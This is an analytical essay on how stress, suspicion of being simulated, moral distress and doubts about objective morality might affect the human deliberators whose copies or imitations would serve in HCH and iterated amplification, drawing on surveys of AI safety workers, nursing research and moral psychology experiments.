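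Some delusional episodes will also coincide with chatbot conversations about simulation theory by chance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people have such a conversation in one month, and that one person in 10,000 has a first delusional episode in any month. Then 100 of the million would have an episode that month even if the conversations were harmless. To estimate the risk from these conversations, researchers would have to compare people who discussed simulation theory with similar people who talked to a chatbot about something else.

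The case is still worth the attention of anyone who designs something like HCH, where a copy's assistants would tend to share his suspicions.

### When the suspicion is correct

Vladimir Slepnev pointed out the problem that an idealized human might decide he is probably in a simulation. He could correctly reach this conclusion without having any symptoms.

If the real Hugh once spent a day at the same kind of desk with the same kind of question, and each of the 11,111 copies in the tree has experiences like his, then 11,112 people have that kind of day and only one of them is flesh and blood. A copy who considers himself equally likely to be any of them should be more than 99.99% sure that he is simulated. He can work this out calmly in five minutes, at a desk that looks and feels completely normal.

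The conclusion could easily change what he does. He may take as long as he can because he expects the simulation to end when he hands in his answer. He may write a letter to the people running it. Or he may decide that the question tests his character and give the answer he thinks will please the examiners. In each case he pursues an aim other than answering the question, and no questionnaire about anxiety or derealization would detect this. Screening out every copy who thinks he might be simulated would remove the ones who reason best.

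It would help to tell the deliberator at the start the truth about his situation and why his answer matters. A good reply to Horgan's worry about the video game is that the people the copy's answer may affect live outside the simulation. Even if his desk and lunch are simulated, he has as much reason to care about those people as the real Hugh does. This works only if he believes what he is told and cares more about them than about his own survival.

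The seriousness of the problem also depends on how engineers build the deliberator. Christiano's 2012 proposal is the harder case, because the simulated brain has centuries to work out where it is and what it wants to do about it. In iterated amplification, the model imitates Hugh, so it will work on the question without distraction if he did, but it will also imitate anything he wrote about whether he was one of the copies.

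## What happens to people who work on AI catastrophe?

Nobody has built HCH, but some people already spend their days on questions it would have to answer, such as whether AI will kill everyone and what could prevent it. They are the closest real-world equivalent to HCH's deliberators, although unlike the copies of Hugh, they have to earn a living, want to impress their colleagues and can tire over years of work. Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed some of them in 2026.

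### Six problems each

Greenberg, who founded the website ClearerThinking.org, described the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to spend their careers on the world's most pressing problems. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out partway. The podcast's host, Rodriguez (2026), puts the number of respondents at about 80 in her summary. Respondents came from several fields, including animal welfare and effective altruism community building, so the results don't describe AI safety alone. Most were between 25 and 45 and had less than ten years' experience.

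Respondents chose the problems they had experienced from a list, and the median person chose six. Sixty-eight percent had trouble switching off from work, 60% had imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job), 59% had some experience of burnout, 56% felt guilt, and 54% felt anxiety or worry. Fewer chose hopelessness or depression (29%) or fear of death, their own or other people's (22%).

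Fifty-two percent said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical disorder such as major depression, but a person can sleep badly and feel guilty every weekend for years without meeting the criteria for any diagnosis.

The percentages could easily be wrong. Even a random sample of 80 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and this sample wasn't random. People who are struggling may be more likely to answer a survey about psychological difficulties. If people with imposter syndrome were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, a true rate of 43% would show up as 60%. The bias could also go the other way, because people who are badly burned out may not have the energy to respond, and those who quit in despair may never have heard of the survey.

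The survey also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people are worse off than junior lawyers, for example. The 52% figure is based on people's ratings of their own effectiveness. A tired researcher may write half as many papers as before and still be right in all of them. The reported results don't measure whether distressed people gave worse answers.

### A permanent state of emergency

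Rodriguez also talked to a couple of therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks. She said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that, according to them, some patients start out elated and then slip into a lasting, low-grade state of emergency. These patients compulsively check news sites and X, and feel they can't slow down because there is so little time. After some years, many alternate between working as hard as they can and crashing. Therapists only see people who seek help, so their reports don't show how common these problems are.

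Constantly checking the news may not get people used to the danger. Greenberg explains why with the example of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend keeps checking the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe for people who keep checking the weather. Someone who reads every story about AI may similarly come to feel that the world is bearable only as long as they keep watch. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, the story only reminds the reader of an old danger.

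Some people need to follow AI news for their work. Greenberg advises choosing a few trusted sources and ignoring the rest, which gives people a reason to stop checking even if they still believe something is wrong.

In cognitive behavioral therapy, patients commonly list the evidence for and against a worry. Someone who worries that a friend dislikes her because he hasn't texted back often feels better after doing this. The exercise is less useful for people who work on AI risk because, as Greenberg points out, they have usually considered the evidence already and concluded that the danger is real. Going over it again won't calm them, though it could improve their estimates. For most anxious patients, a more accurate belief is also less frightening, but a researcher who finds a mistake in a reassuring argument becomes more afraid as their estimate improves.

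Rodriguez admitted being drawn to the idea that strong fear is the correct response to an enormous danger. Greenberg answered with a thought experiment from the psychiatrist David Burns, in which a magic dial lets people choose how much fear they feel. Rodriguez said she would turn hers down a long way, though not to zero. This suggests that much of her fear served no purpose she valued, even though she still believed in the danger.

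Some patients also struggle with ordinary plans, such as whether to have children or save for retirement. One psychotherapist who treats people in AI safety describes, with the details changed, an engineer at an anti-aging company. The engineer expected AI either to destroy humanity or to stop aging without his help, so he quit his job. He also wondered whether there was any point in exercising or flossing.

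An observer can't easily tell whether this man is depressed or has just acted on a forecast. If AI will bring extinction or utopia within a few years, he probably can stop flossing. But a 20% chance that it takes forty years, or changes less than he expects, is reason enough to look after his teeth. His mistake may therefore be overconfidence in the forecast, which a calm person could share.

People in the field have written many posts about coping with such expectations. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects many of them, and their advice varies widely. One writer suggests that people who discuss AI doom online are often using intense thought to avoid emotional pain, and recommends that they stop. Another says that the problem's difficulty makes him want to work on it. A third argues that a small chance of catastrophe needn't change anyone's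 life plans much, since people already live with a risk of about 1% of dying in a car crash. The compilers note that this argument depends on the chance being fairly small.

### Jessica Taylor's breakdown

Jessica Taylor's case was much more serious. From 2015 to 2017 she was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Many people there also attended events at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught techniques for thinking better. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), Taylor describes a psychotic break in October 2017 that involved psychedelic drugs, which she had taken partly to fix several mental problems at once. She believed she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world with demonic powers. For several days she was catatonic, afraid she would hurt people if she moved. She spent one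 to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and was severely depressed for months afterwards.

Taylor thinks that her work contributed. MIRI had become so secretive that researchers weren't supposed to ask each other what they were working on. She wanted to publish a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive, but people discouraged her because open discussion might make it arrive sooner. After more than a year of being told that a blog post could help destroy the world, she came to believe that she could destroy it with subtle movements of her mind. In a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), she adds that her job included thinking about scenarios in which an AI tortures astronomical numbers of people, and she calls her delusion of having created hell "a natural extension of this line of thought".

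The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied under Taylor's first post that she had left out the main cause, a group of MIRI's critics that she belonged to. He said the group made people paranoid about MIRI and encouraged them to take drugs. Taylor disputes this in *Occupational Infohazards*. She had taken psychedelics, and had felt that people around her were behaving harmfully, before she talked much with the group's central figure. She also knew of at least two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without much contact with him.

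Another participant in the discussion of *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, who had also had a psychotic break, suspected that much of the apparent link was a selection effect. The central figure had said he looked for people with a personality trait called psychoticism, so his friends may have been at higher risk before they met him. MIRI may likewise have attracted people already prone to feel responsible for the whole world.

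Nate Soares, one of MIRI's leaders, wrote that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but that she had misunderstood him in some conversations. For example, when he talked about what "we" could do with advanced AI, he meant humanity, and she may have thought he meant MIRI. He remembered that such misunderstandings were a regular problem in the period before she left.

Taylor's life around that time involved psychedelics, lost sleep, secrecy, distrust and frightening subject matter, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects. The content of her delusions doesn't show what caused them either, because delusions often draw on whatever is already on a person's mind. An AI researcher who becomes psychotic because of a drug may well have delusions about AI.

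Taylor had paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her, and she thought through how different decision theories would respond to a gun. But she writes that, if asked to bet, she would have bet strongly against an assassination. Apparently she could be very frightened of something and still judge its probability sensibly, though she wrote this four years later, and hindsight may have affected how she remembered her estimate. When she was later psychotic, she thought she might have started World War III, and by then her estimates would have been useless. Severe illness can clearly ruin judgment, but her earlier fear may not have ruined hers.

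### The end of the world or a bad job?

People who discussed Greenberg's results online disagreed about whether the prospect of catastrophe explained them. One argued that the results resemble those of early-career academics, who also work long hours, compete for status and worry about their next job. People in the field have a reason to be suspicious of the idea that their work is stressful because it is so important, since it flatters them.

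The commenter supported this with figures that a chatbot had found. They came from two surveys by the journal *Nature* (one of 6,320 PhD students in 2019 and one of 7,600 postdocs), smaller studies in Australia and Berlin, and a meta-analysis on PhD students' mental health.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Figures quoted for early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble switching off | 68% | 78% of PhD students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
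| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of Australian PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% felt anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Depression | 29% felt hopeless or depressed | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

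The two columns measure different things. Someone who worries about work on Sunday evenings can tick "anxiety or worry" without having clinically significant symptoms, so the gap between 54% and 17% doesn't show that AI researchers are three times as anxious. The figures for imposter syndrome are easier to compare, but the 18-point gap between them would almost disappear if people with imposter syndrome had been twice as likely to answer Greenberg's survey. At most, the comparison shows that similar distress is common in other competitive research jobs.

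Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion. Academia has poor pay, too many PhDs and little job security, while AI safety has plenty of money. If AI safety researchers are just as unhappy without those problems, something else must be the cause, and the threat of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

The first commenter replied that many people in AI safety don't have secure jobs either. One estimate was that AI safety organizations had about 1,100 full-time positions in 2025, while people who run training programs expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships in 2026. Many fellowships last only a few months, and then the fellows apply for another fellowship, a grant or a job. The estimates aren't directly comparable, since one person can hold several fellowships in a year, but they suggest that job insecurity is more than a minor problem.

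This reply seems right about the jobs, but it doesn't show that believing in catastrophe is harmless. The two explanations also overlap. Somebody who thinks humanity has five years left may accept a three-month contract, work every weekend and lose touch with friends because of that belief. Adjusting for working hours would then remove part of the belief's effect. A better study would compare people who have similar contracts but disagree about the danger, and people who agree about the danger but have different contracts.

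Climate scientists would make a useful comparison because they also study a global threat, and some have permanent jobs. If those with permanent jobs felt as much guilt and worry as the people in Greenberg's survey, job insecurity could hardly be the main cause. If they were much calmer, job insecurity would seem more important, although a threat that unfolds over decades may also be easier to live with than one expected within five years.

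The cause of the distress matters for HCH because engineers can change a deliberator's working conditions much more easily than they can change the question. Hugh could have a permanent contract and regular hours while they record his answers, and his copies would not need to apply for fellowships. He should cope better than the people in the survey if their distress comes mostly from insecure jobs, but these conditions won't help him much if it comes mostly from thinking about extinction.

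Greenberg's results slightly favor working conditions as the cause of distress, since the four most common problems occur in many demanding jobs and fear of death ranked near the bottom. However, some of the guilt probably comes from the stakes. One respondent wrote that the need in the world is effectively unlimited, so no amount of work feels like enough. This is close to the moral perfectionism that makes some people scrupulous, and shorter working days wouldn't necessarily cure it.

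### What people get out of the work

Some respondents complained that the survey had no option for saying the work had improved their mental health. A couple of them had struggled with hopelessness that largely went away once they had something to do. Others said their anxiety fell when they started working on the problem, because making even a small contribution was easier to bear than waiting. This resembles behavioral activation, an effective treatment for depression in which patients return to activities they used to value without waiting until they feel like it.

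Rodriguez remembers a high when she first became convinced that the risks were real. She felt she had learned something important and could help with a problem that few people took seriously, and she found the ideas as interesting as good science fiction. Greenberg adds that the work can give people a sense of meaning and a community. Judging by research on purpose in life, both probably protect against depression. But people who hated the work may have left, which would make it look better for mental health than it is.

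The community can also make it harder to rest. Greenberg, who lives in New York, has been shocked on visits to the San Francisco Bay Area by social events where every conversation was about AI. Many respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. Among people who had tried remedies, those who had talked to friends and family, gone to therapy or taken medication were especially likely to say it had helped.

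These benefits create a different risk to judgment. In the discussion of *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, one person recalls arguing with a committed effective altruist and starting to feel bad because the argument called the other person's whole life into question. Someone whose job, friends and sense of purpose depend on believing that AI is dangerous has strong reasons to keep believing it. They may also be happy, so a screening test for distress wouldn't catch this problem. Whether fear itself biases forecasts is a separate question.

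A strategy that helps someone cope can also distort their forecasts. Rodriguez calms herself by focusing on the possible futures in which her work could make a difference, since she can't help in the others. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe whatever anyone does, a 40% chance that things will go well anyway, and a 30% chance that the outcome depends on people's efforts. It makes sense to plan for the last case, but to estimate the chance of catastrophe she has to count all three, which gives an answer between 30% and 60%. After years of thinking mainly about the last case, she could easily come to feel that everything depends on effort, even though she gave that case only a 30% chance.

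## What happens to people who make grave moral decisions again and again?

The people Greenberg surveyed mostly worry about a disaster that hasn't happened. A nurse in intensive care faces smaller questions, such as whether to keep a dying man on a ventilator, but she faces them week after week with the patient in front of her. Researchers have studied distress in hospital staff for four decades, so hospitals are the obvious place to learn what repeated moral decisions do to people.

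### Is it distress if nobody is stopping you?

Andrew Jameton named moral distress in a 1984 textbook on nursing ethics. It arises, according to the definition quoted in *Moral distress*, when someone "knows the right thing to do, but institutional constraints make it nearly impossible".

In *Understanding and Addressing Moral Distress*, Epstein and Delgado give the example of Mr. Jones, an 82-year-old with dementia who kicks and punches his caregivers, three of whom have needed emergency treatment. The nurses are sure he should have a mild sedative, but his wife refuses, and the doctors see him too briefly to grasp how serious the problem is. Epstein and Delgado contrast this moral distress with an ethical dilemma, in which a family wants a feeding tube for a 92-year-old man, the staff want to keep him comfortable without one, and both sides have reasonable arguments.

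*Moral Distress Scores of Nurses Working in Intensive Care Units for Adults* explains that Jameton treated moral uncertainty, moral dilemmas and moral distress as three separate experiences. By Jameton's definition, a copy of Hugh would hardly ever feel moral distress, because nobody prevents him from writing what he thinks is right. His trouble is that he doesn't know what is right. If constraint is what hurts nurses, forty years of research on them has little to do with HCH.

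The philosopher Carina Fourie and Campbell and colleagues have argued that Jameton's definition of moral distress is too narrow. Fourie pointed out that the person obstructing a nurse is often a colleague who honestly disagrees with her. Interviews with critical care nurses in *What is ‘moral distress’ in nursing?* support the critics, since the nurses described distress from feeling uncertain, conflicted or torn. By 2017 Jameton himself acknowledged significant open questions about the definition, according to *Causes of moral distress among midwives*.

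*REASONS TO REDEFINE MORAL DISTRESS* rejects the claim that constraint is the only morally relevant cause of moral distress. Researchers in many countries have found that constraints distress staff, but they mostly used a questionnaire that lists constraints and asks how upsetting each one is, so they could not have discovered other causes that way.

*Moral distress and injury in the public health professional workforce* reports a survey of 629 public health professionals during the pandemic. Of these, 52% reported distress after doing something they judged wrong or ethically problematic, 24% after doing something they were unsure about, and 38% after doing something they judged right. Someone in the last group might, for example, think a ban on hospital visitors was correct and still feel terrible about it. The survey doesn't show that doing wrong is twice as distressing as being unsure,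 because people may have had more occasions for it.

So a deliberator who is free to answer as he likes could still become distressed. *Moral Distress and Austerity* similarly argues that more resources would remove the distress that comes from shortages, but that some ethical problems would be just as hard in a hospital with plenty of staff and beds. Hugh has plenty of assistants, so the problems he has left are of this second kind.

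### The crescendo

Moral distress can outlast the situation that caused it. Bioethicists use the term "moral residue" for what people carry with them from times when they compromised themselves or let others compromise them. Epstein and Hamric (2009) proposed in *Moral Distress, Moral Residue, and the Crescendo Effect* that this residue accumulates.

Suppose Mr. Jones has a stroke and moves to a hospital. His nurses' distress drops sharply, but not to zero, because they remember that nobody listened to them. When the next violent patient arrives, they think "here we go again," and their distress starts from a higher level than last time. The table uses an invented scale to show this pattern over four equally bad episodes, alongside two alternatives.

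| Episode | Crescendo: peak | Crescendo: residue afterwards | Full recovery: peak | Habituation: peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 23 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 40 | 17 |

In the crescendo columns, each episode adds 40 points and 10 of them never go away, so distress rises without limit. If the rule changes slightly, so that a quarter of each peak remains instead, the first four peaks are 40, 50, 52.5 and 53.1, and later peaks never exceed 53.3. Both versions count as a crescendo, but most people could probably tolerate the second.

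Epstein and Hamric thought that mounting moral residue could lead people to become numb and stop noticing moral problems, object more forcefully, or burn out. The possibility of numbness makes the theory hard to refute. A rise in nurses' distress over the years would look like the crescendo, but a fall could also fit the theory, because the nurses may have gone numb. To tell numbness from healthy adaptation, a researcher would have to check whether experienced nurses still notice moral problems.

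If each copy of Hugh starts afresh, no copy carries distress left over from earlier questions. The real Hugh might, because engineers would need to record many of his answers.

### Scoring moral distress

Recent studies mainly use the Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals, which lists 27 situations, such as having more patients than one can safely care for, or following a family's wish for aggressive treatment that one thinks is bad for the patient. According to *Moral Distress and Intention to Leave Current Position Among Registered Dietitians*, people rate how often each situation happens to them and how much it distresses them, both from 0 to 4. Multiplying the two ratings for each situation and adding up the 27 products gives a total between 0 and 432.

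Multiplying frequency by severity gives a rare but devastating event the same score (1 × 4) as a constant minor annoyance (4 × 1). Hugh's total would be close to zero however bad he felt, because he has no patients, no understaffed ward and no hospital administrators.

Epstein, Whitehead and colleagues, in *Enhancing Understanding of Moral Distress*, tested the questionnaire on 653 staff at two academic medical centers. Nurses averaged 112 and physicians 96, a small difference compared with how much scores varied within each profession. An average of 112 is about 4 per situation, the score a nurse would get if every situation on the list happened to her now and then and bothered her moderately.

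The gap between people who were thinking of quitting and people who weren't was more than four times as large, at roughly one standard deviation. *Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version* and *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* report gaps in the same direction.

| Study | Group | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Nurses | 112 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Physicians | 96 |
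| Epstein and colleagues | Considering leaving their position | 168 |
| Epstein and colleagues | Not considering leaving | 94 |
| *Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version* | Considering leaving because of moral distress | 148 |
| *Adaptation and validation of the Brazilian version* | Not considering leaving for that reason | 92 |
| *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* | Had intended to leave a position because of moral distress | 120 |
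| *Translation and validation of the Japanese version* | Had not | 84 |

The Brazilian and Japanese studies asked whether people wanted to leave because of moral distress. Anyone who said yes was already reporting distress, which explains part of the gap. Epstein and colleagues also asked about everything in a single survey, and a nurse who is sick of her job may rate all 27 situations as worse than a contented colleague would.

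In *The relationship between moral distress, burnout, and considering leaving a hospital job*, Maunder, Heeney and colleagues (2023) followed staff at a Toronto hospital for fifteen months. Among the 151 who dealt with patients, those who were cold and detached towards them in autumn 2020 had more moral distress the following spring. Those with more moral distress that spring were more burned out in early 2022 and more likely to be considering leaving their jobs. Maunder and colleagues suggest that burnout and moral distress worsen each other.

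That may be right, but the evidence for the second half of the circle is weaker than it looks. The analysis predicting burnout in 2022 adjusted for age and type of job, but not for how burned out people had been in 2020. Staff who were burned out all along would produce the same result.

Hospital staff report fairly low moral distress on average. *Estimation of moral distress among nurses* pooled 86 papers covering 19,537 nurses and found a mean of 2.55 on a scale from 0 to 10. In *Appropriateness of care and moral distress among neonatal intensive care unit staff*, de Boer, van Rosmalen and colleagues (2016) questioned 117 Dutch nurses and physicians after each of five randomly chosen shifts. Few shifts involved a morally distressing situation, but when one did, the distress could be intense, particularly if staff thought a baby was getting too much treatment. An average over many shifts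 is therefore a poor guide to HCH, where some copies would get only the worst kind of question.

### Has anyone observed a crescendo?

A proper test would measure the same people before, during and after several similar episodes, and check whether their lowest level of distress between episodes rises. Most existing studies fall well short of this. Watts, Sydor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 articles in *Registered Nurses' and nursing students' perspectives on moral distress and its effects* and found that most were correlational and used whichever participants were easiest to recruit.

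The follow-up study closest to this question took place at a teaching hospital in Mexico City. *Physicians' Distress Related to Moral Issues and Mental Health* (Cooper-Bribiesca, Rascón-Martínez and colleagues, 2023) assessed 108 physicians at the end of one wave of COVID-19 and again three months later. Moral distress had fallen by then, but moral injury, a lasting sense of having violated one's moral code or of betrayal by others, had not. The paper cites an American survey of 96 frontline health workers that found the same pattern during the first months of the pandemic.

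The moral injury score is weak evidence of a lingering effect. The physicians were asked to recall their experiences during the whole pandemic, and those experiences were the same in August as in May, so there was little reason to expect the score to fall. Two measurements also can't show whether moral injury starts from a higher level in a third or fourth wave.

*Hard then, harder now* (2025) followed 45 trainee doctors from before the pandemic into its first year. Their average total score on a 36-item questionnaire did not change significantly, but the average intensity of their distress rose from 62.2 to 68.3. Two items rose significantly, one about keeping hopelessly ill patients on ventilators and the other about fear of retribution for speaking up. With 36 tests, chance would produce about two significant changes. In a crescendo, people react more strongly to an episode that is no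 worse than the last one. Here the work itself got worse, so even the rise in intensity isn't good evidence for a crescendo.

If residue builds up, experienced staff should be more distressed than newcomers, so other researchers compare the two groups. In the Japanese study, experienced staff were more distressed, but only slightly. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Moral Distress Among Surgeons* found no significant difference in distress by time in service among 45 cancer surgeons, though a survey that small could easily miss one. Epstein and Delgado describe the earlier findings as inconsistent.

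This comparison is unreliable anyway because distressed people quit. Suppose ten nurses start with a distress score of 60. Over five years, five rise to 120 and the other five stay at 60, so the average for all ten rises to 90. If four of the five distressed nurses leave, the six who remain average 70, and the measured rise is 10 points instead of 30.

Some staff describe something like a crescendo. Emergency workers in Stockholm, interviewed for *Either you feel bad and stay, or you’re smart and leave*, spoke of a vicious cycle in which repeated episodes left them less able to cope with the next one. Their accounts deserve weight because people can notice changes in themselves that a questionnaire misses, but the workers may also be describing ordinary exhaustion. The crescendo effect is still plausible, but researchers cite it far more often than they test it.

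### People whose job is to advise

Nurses usually carry out other people's decisions. Clinical ethicists are closer to a copy of Hugh, because they take hard questions from staff and families, think about them, and send back a recommendation. A team led by Connie Ulrich of the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 23 clinical ethicists across the United States between November 2020 and April 2021 about how they had fared in the pandemic, Medical Brief reports. The ethicists described increasingly complex problems and moral distress that was "endemic". They also had to switch from asking what was best for one patient to asking what was best for a population. Thinking about the far future requires a similar but larger switch.

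The interviews took place during an emergency and included no distress score or earlier measurement, so they can't show whether ethicists become more distressed as they handle more cases. But they give good reason to doubt that having only an advisory role protects ethicists from distress.

Hospitals differ in how they spread this work. Relias Media describes a hospital system in Houston where five professors consult on ethics at one hospital, while volunteers at the others review difficult cases as a group. Some community hospitals have a single full-time ethicist. Sharing cases is supposed to lower the risk of burnout, and it gives ethicists someone to talk to about the existential side of the work. HCH also shares the work, among thousands of copies, but they are all copies of the same person, so they can't give each other a fresh perspective.

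Staff who consult an ethicist tend to feel better afterward. In one survey covered by *Clinical ethics consultations*, 28 of 35 respondents said that involving the ethics service had at least somewhat reduced their moral distress. In another, physicians became more confident in their final plan after 41 consultations and less confident after three. Neither result shows that the plans improved, because bad advice would get similar ratings if it were delivered reassuringly.

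Staff who counsel parents before an extremely premature birth also give advice without making the final decision. In *National survey of perinatal professionals’ experiences and approaches*, 171 people answered the questions about moral distress, and some in every profession reported it. Of the 38 who explained the cause, 14 said the decision didn't seem to be in the baby's best interests, which was the most common reason. A copy of Hugh could feel the same way if he saw that the copy above him had ignored his answer, but in HCH he would never find out.

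There is also evidence that people adapt. Disaster responders, who may have to choose which patients to treat first, said in *Dealing with difficult choices* that they learned more with each mission, grew as people and professionals, and found that making a difference outweighed the difficulty. The researchers warn that they interviewed only people who still do this work. Two-thirds of the staff in *Moral distress in healthcare professionals working with motor neuron disease* recognized moral distress in their work, but they generally rated its intensity as low. Practice may have helped some of them cope, but people who can't bear to watch patients slowly lose the ability to move and breathe may also choose a different specialty.

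Discussing cases regularly might also help. *Reducing moral distress through interdisciplinary collaboration* reports that the situations staff found most distressing were less frequent and less severe a year after a neonatal unit began a weekly conference with palliative care specialists. The ranking of these situations hardly changed, and continuing life support against the child's interests stayed at the top. Other changes on the unit during that year could also explain the improvement.

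### Walking away and getting it wrong

Most of the harm in these studies is withdrawal. Distressed staff think about leaving, and some do. Some of the emergency workers in Stockholm said they had become less engaged with patients. The equivalent in a tree would be a copy who writes two careful sentences about a question that deserved two pages. His answer would be less complete, though everything in it might be accurate.

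Withdrawal can also change who is left to decide. *Adverse Moral Selection*, a theoretical paper, combines two ideas, that some distressed clinicians go numb and that others quit, to examine the effect on the workforce. If the people most troubled by overtreatment leave first, the remaining staff will mind it less on average, even if no individual has changed their mind. Copies of Hugh can't resign, but if engineers record a team of people over several years and the most sensitive members drop out, the model will unintentionally learn mainly from those who stayed.

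None of the studies described here tested whether people's moral decisions became less accurate or less consistent as their distress rose. *The relationship between moral distress and clinical care quality among nurses* comes closest, but it measured nurses at a single point in time, so it can't show whether distress worsened their care or poor care caused their distress. Care quality also depends on staffing and skill. A nurse can be right about whether to sedate a patient and still be too tired to check on him as often as she should.

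The research was not designed to answer this question. In defining moral distress, Jameton assumed that the distressed person knows what is right, and the standard questionnaire doesn't test whether they do. Two nurses who each think a different baby is being overtreated may get the same score, even if one is right and the other has misjudged the baby's chances. People with high distress could even have better judgment, if those who notice the most problems are also the most upset by them. Epstein and Delgado mention a suggestion that moral distress can make nurses more aware of ethical problems.

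Researchers could test whether clinical ethicists are consistent without settling what is right. They could give the ethicists the same twenty written cases every year, with names and other irrelevant details changed, and measure their distress each time. An ethicist who recommends stopping treatment in one version of a case and continuing it in another has made a mistake in at least one of them. A few cases could contain a serious problem that nobody mentions, such as a patient who was never asked what she wanted. Ethicists whose distress is falling have adapted if they still notice the problem, but may have gone numb if they overlook it.

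Asylum judges would suit such a study too, because they decide many similar claims and leave a record of each decision. Suppose a court assigns claims at random, and one judge goes from granting 40% to granting 20% while her colleagues stay at 40%. Over hundreds of claims, luck is an unlikely explanation, so her standards have probably changed. Researchers couldn't tell from the figures whether she had been too generous before or was too harsh now, and they would need a measure of her distress over the same years to begin to connect it with the change. In Canada, two practitioners independently assess each request for assisted dying, so researchers could check whether they disagree more often when one of them is distressed.

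## Does coming to believe that nothing is objectively right or wrong weaken motivation?

Most ethicists and asylum judges presumably think that some answers are better than others, though they often disagree about a case. Hugh may start his day thinking so too, but if he is asking what humanity ought to do with the far future, he will eventually wonder what makes an answer right, and he may decide that nothing does.

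Suppose a man kicks a dog for fun. A moral realist thinks this would be wrong even if everybody approved of it, just as 1 + 1 would still be 2 if everybody thought it was 3. A moral anti-realist thinks there are no moral facts of this kind, and that the wrongness of kicking the dog depends on what people value. She may be as angry as the realist and just as quick to call the police. A nihilist thinks that nothing matters, including the dog's pain.

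Many anti-realists think things can matter without mattering independently of us. People who assume otherwise can easily move from anti-realism to nihilism. They may reason that if kicking dogs is wrong only because we care about dogs, then it isn't really wrong, so it doesn't matter. Whether Hugh shares their assumption may affect his work more than whether he believes in moral facts.

### A question outside the subway

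Young and Durwin (2012), in *Moral realism as moral motivation*, tested whether people behave differently when reminded of the view that morality is objective or the view that it isn't. Durwin collected donations for a children's charity near subway stations in Boston. He asked 46 passers-by whether they agreed that "some things are just morally right or wrong" wherever you come from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our values, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked 47 others neither question.

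People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as people in either of the other groups. The anti-realist question made no detectable difference. Durwin knew which question he had asked when he tried to persuade reluctant people to give, so he may have tried harder with some of them. But Young and Durwin report the same basic pattern with canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis, which removes much of this worry.

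In a second experiment, online volunteers answered one question and then said how much they would give to a charity of their choice, up to $20, if they had the chance.

| Statement people were asked about | People | Average pledge | Pledged anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some things are just right or wrong | 74 | $9.86 | 80% |
| Each person has to discover their own moral truths | 58 | $7.32 | 90% |
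| Online studies are beneficial | 59 | $6.17 | 90% |

The realist group pledged about half a standard deviation more than the group with the neutral statement. The increase came from more people pledging the full $20, as slightly fewer people pledged anything at all (a difference that could be due to chance). The anti-realist group pledged a little more than the neutral group, which could also be due to chance. Neither experiment found evidence that thinking about anti-realism makes people less generous.

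The questions probably didn't change anyone's view, since 195 of the 200 online participants agreed with whichever statement they got. Plenty of realists would also agree that people have to discover moral truths for themselves. No other team seems to have published a direct replication.

*Exposure to moral relativism compromises moral behavior* (Rai and Holyoak, 2013) did report harm. People who read an argument for tolerating female genital mutilation because morality is relative to culture were more likely to cheat in a raffle for a real prize than either a control group or people who read an absolutist argument against the practice. In a second experiment, people who read an absolutist definition of morality were less willing to commit petty theft than those who read a relativist one.

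The raffle result is the best experimental evidence here that doubting objective morality makes people behave worse. But the relativist text also defended a practice that most readers presumably find horrifying. Reading a defense of something terrible might make people behave worse even if the defense didn't rely on relativism. A fairer test would use relativism to defend something harmless, such as eating with one's hands.

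Brief moral prompts in general have a poor record, which is another reason for caution. In a well-known 2008 study, people who tried to list the Ten Commandments cheated less on a task afterwards. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Effect of Moral Reminders on Cheating Behavior* reports that 19 laboratories repeated the study with 4,674 people and could not reproduce the effect.

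### How the free-will finding fell apart

Research on free will has gone through the same cycle, with far more data. In *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, Vohs and Schooler (2008) had 30 students read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. Half read that free will is an illusion, and the others read about consciousness, with no mention of free will. All the students then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer and were told that, because of a fault, it would show each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

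Vohs and Schooler point out that doing nothing counted as cheating in the first experiment, so the passage may have made people passive rather than dishonest. Passivity would be the more worrying result for a deliberator. They therefore ran a second experiment with 122 students, some of whom marked their own tests, shredded them and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had spent fifteen minutes on statements such as "we are biological computers" took more money than any other group. The researchers knew only how much each group took in total, so one or two greedy students per group could have produced the difference. Vohs and Schooler have issued a version with corrected statistics for this experiment.

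The students' moods did not differ between conditions in either experiment, so if the effect is real, it doesn't work through distress.

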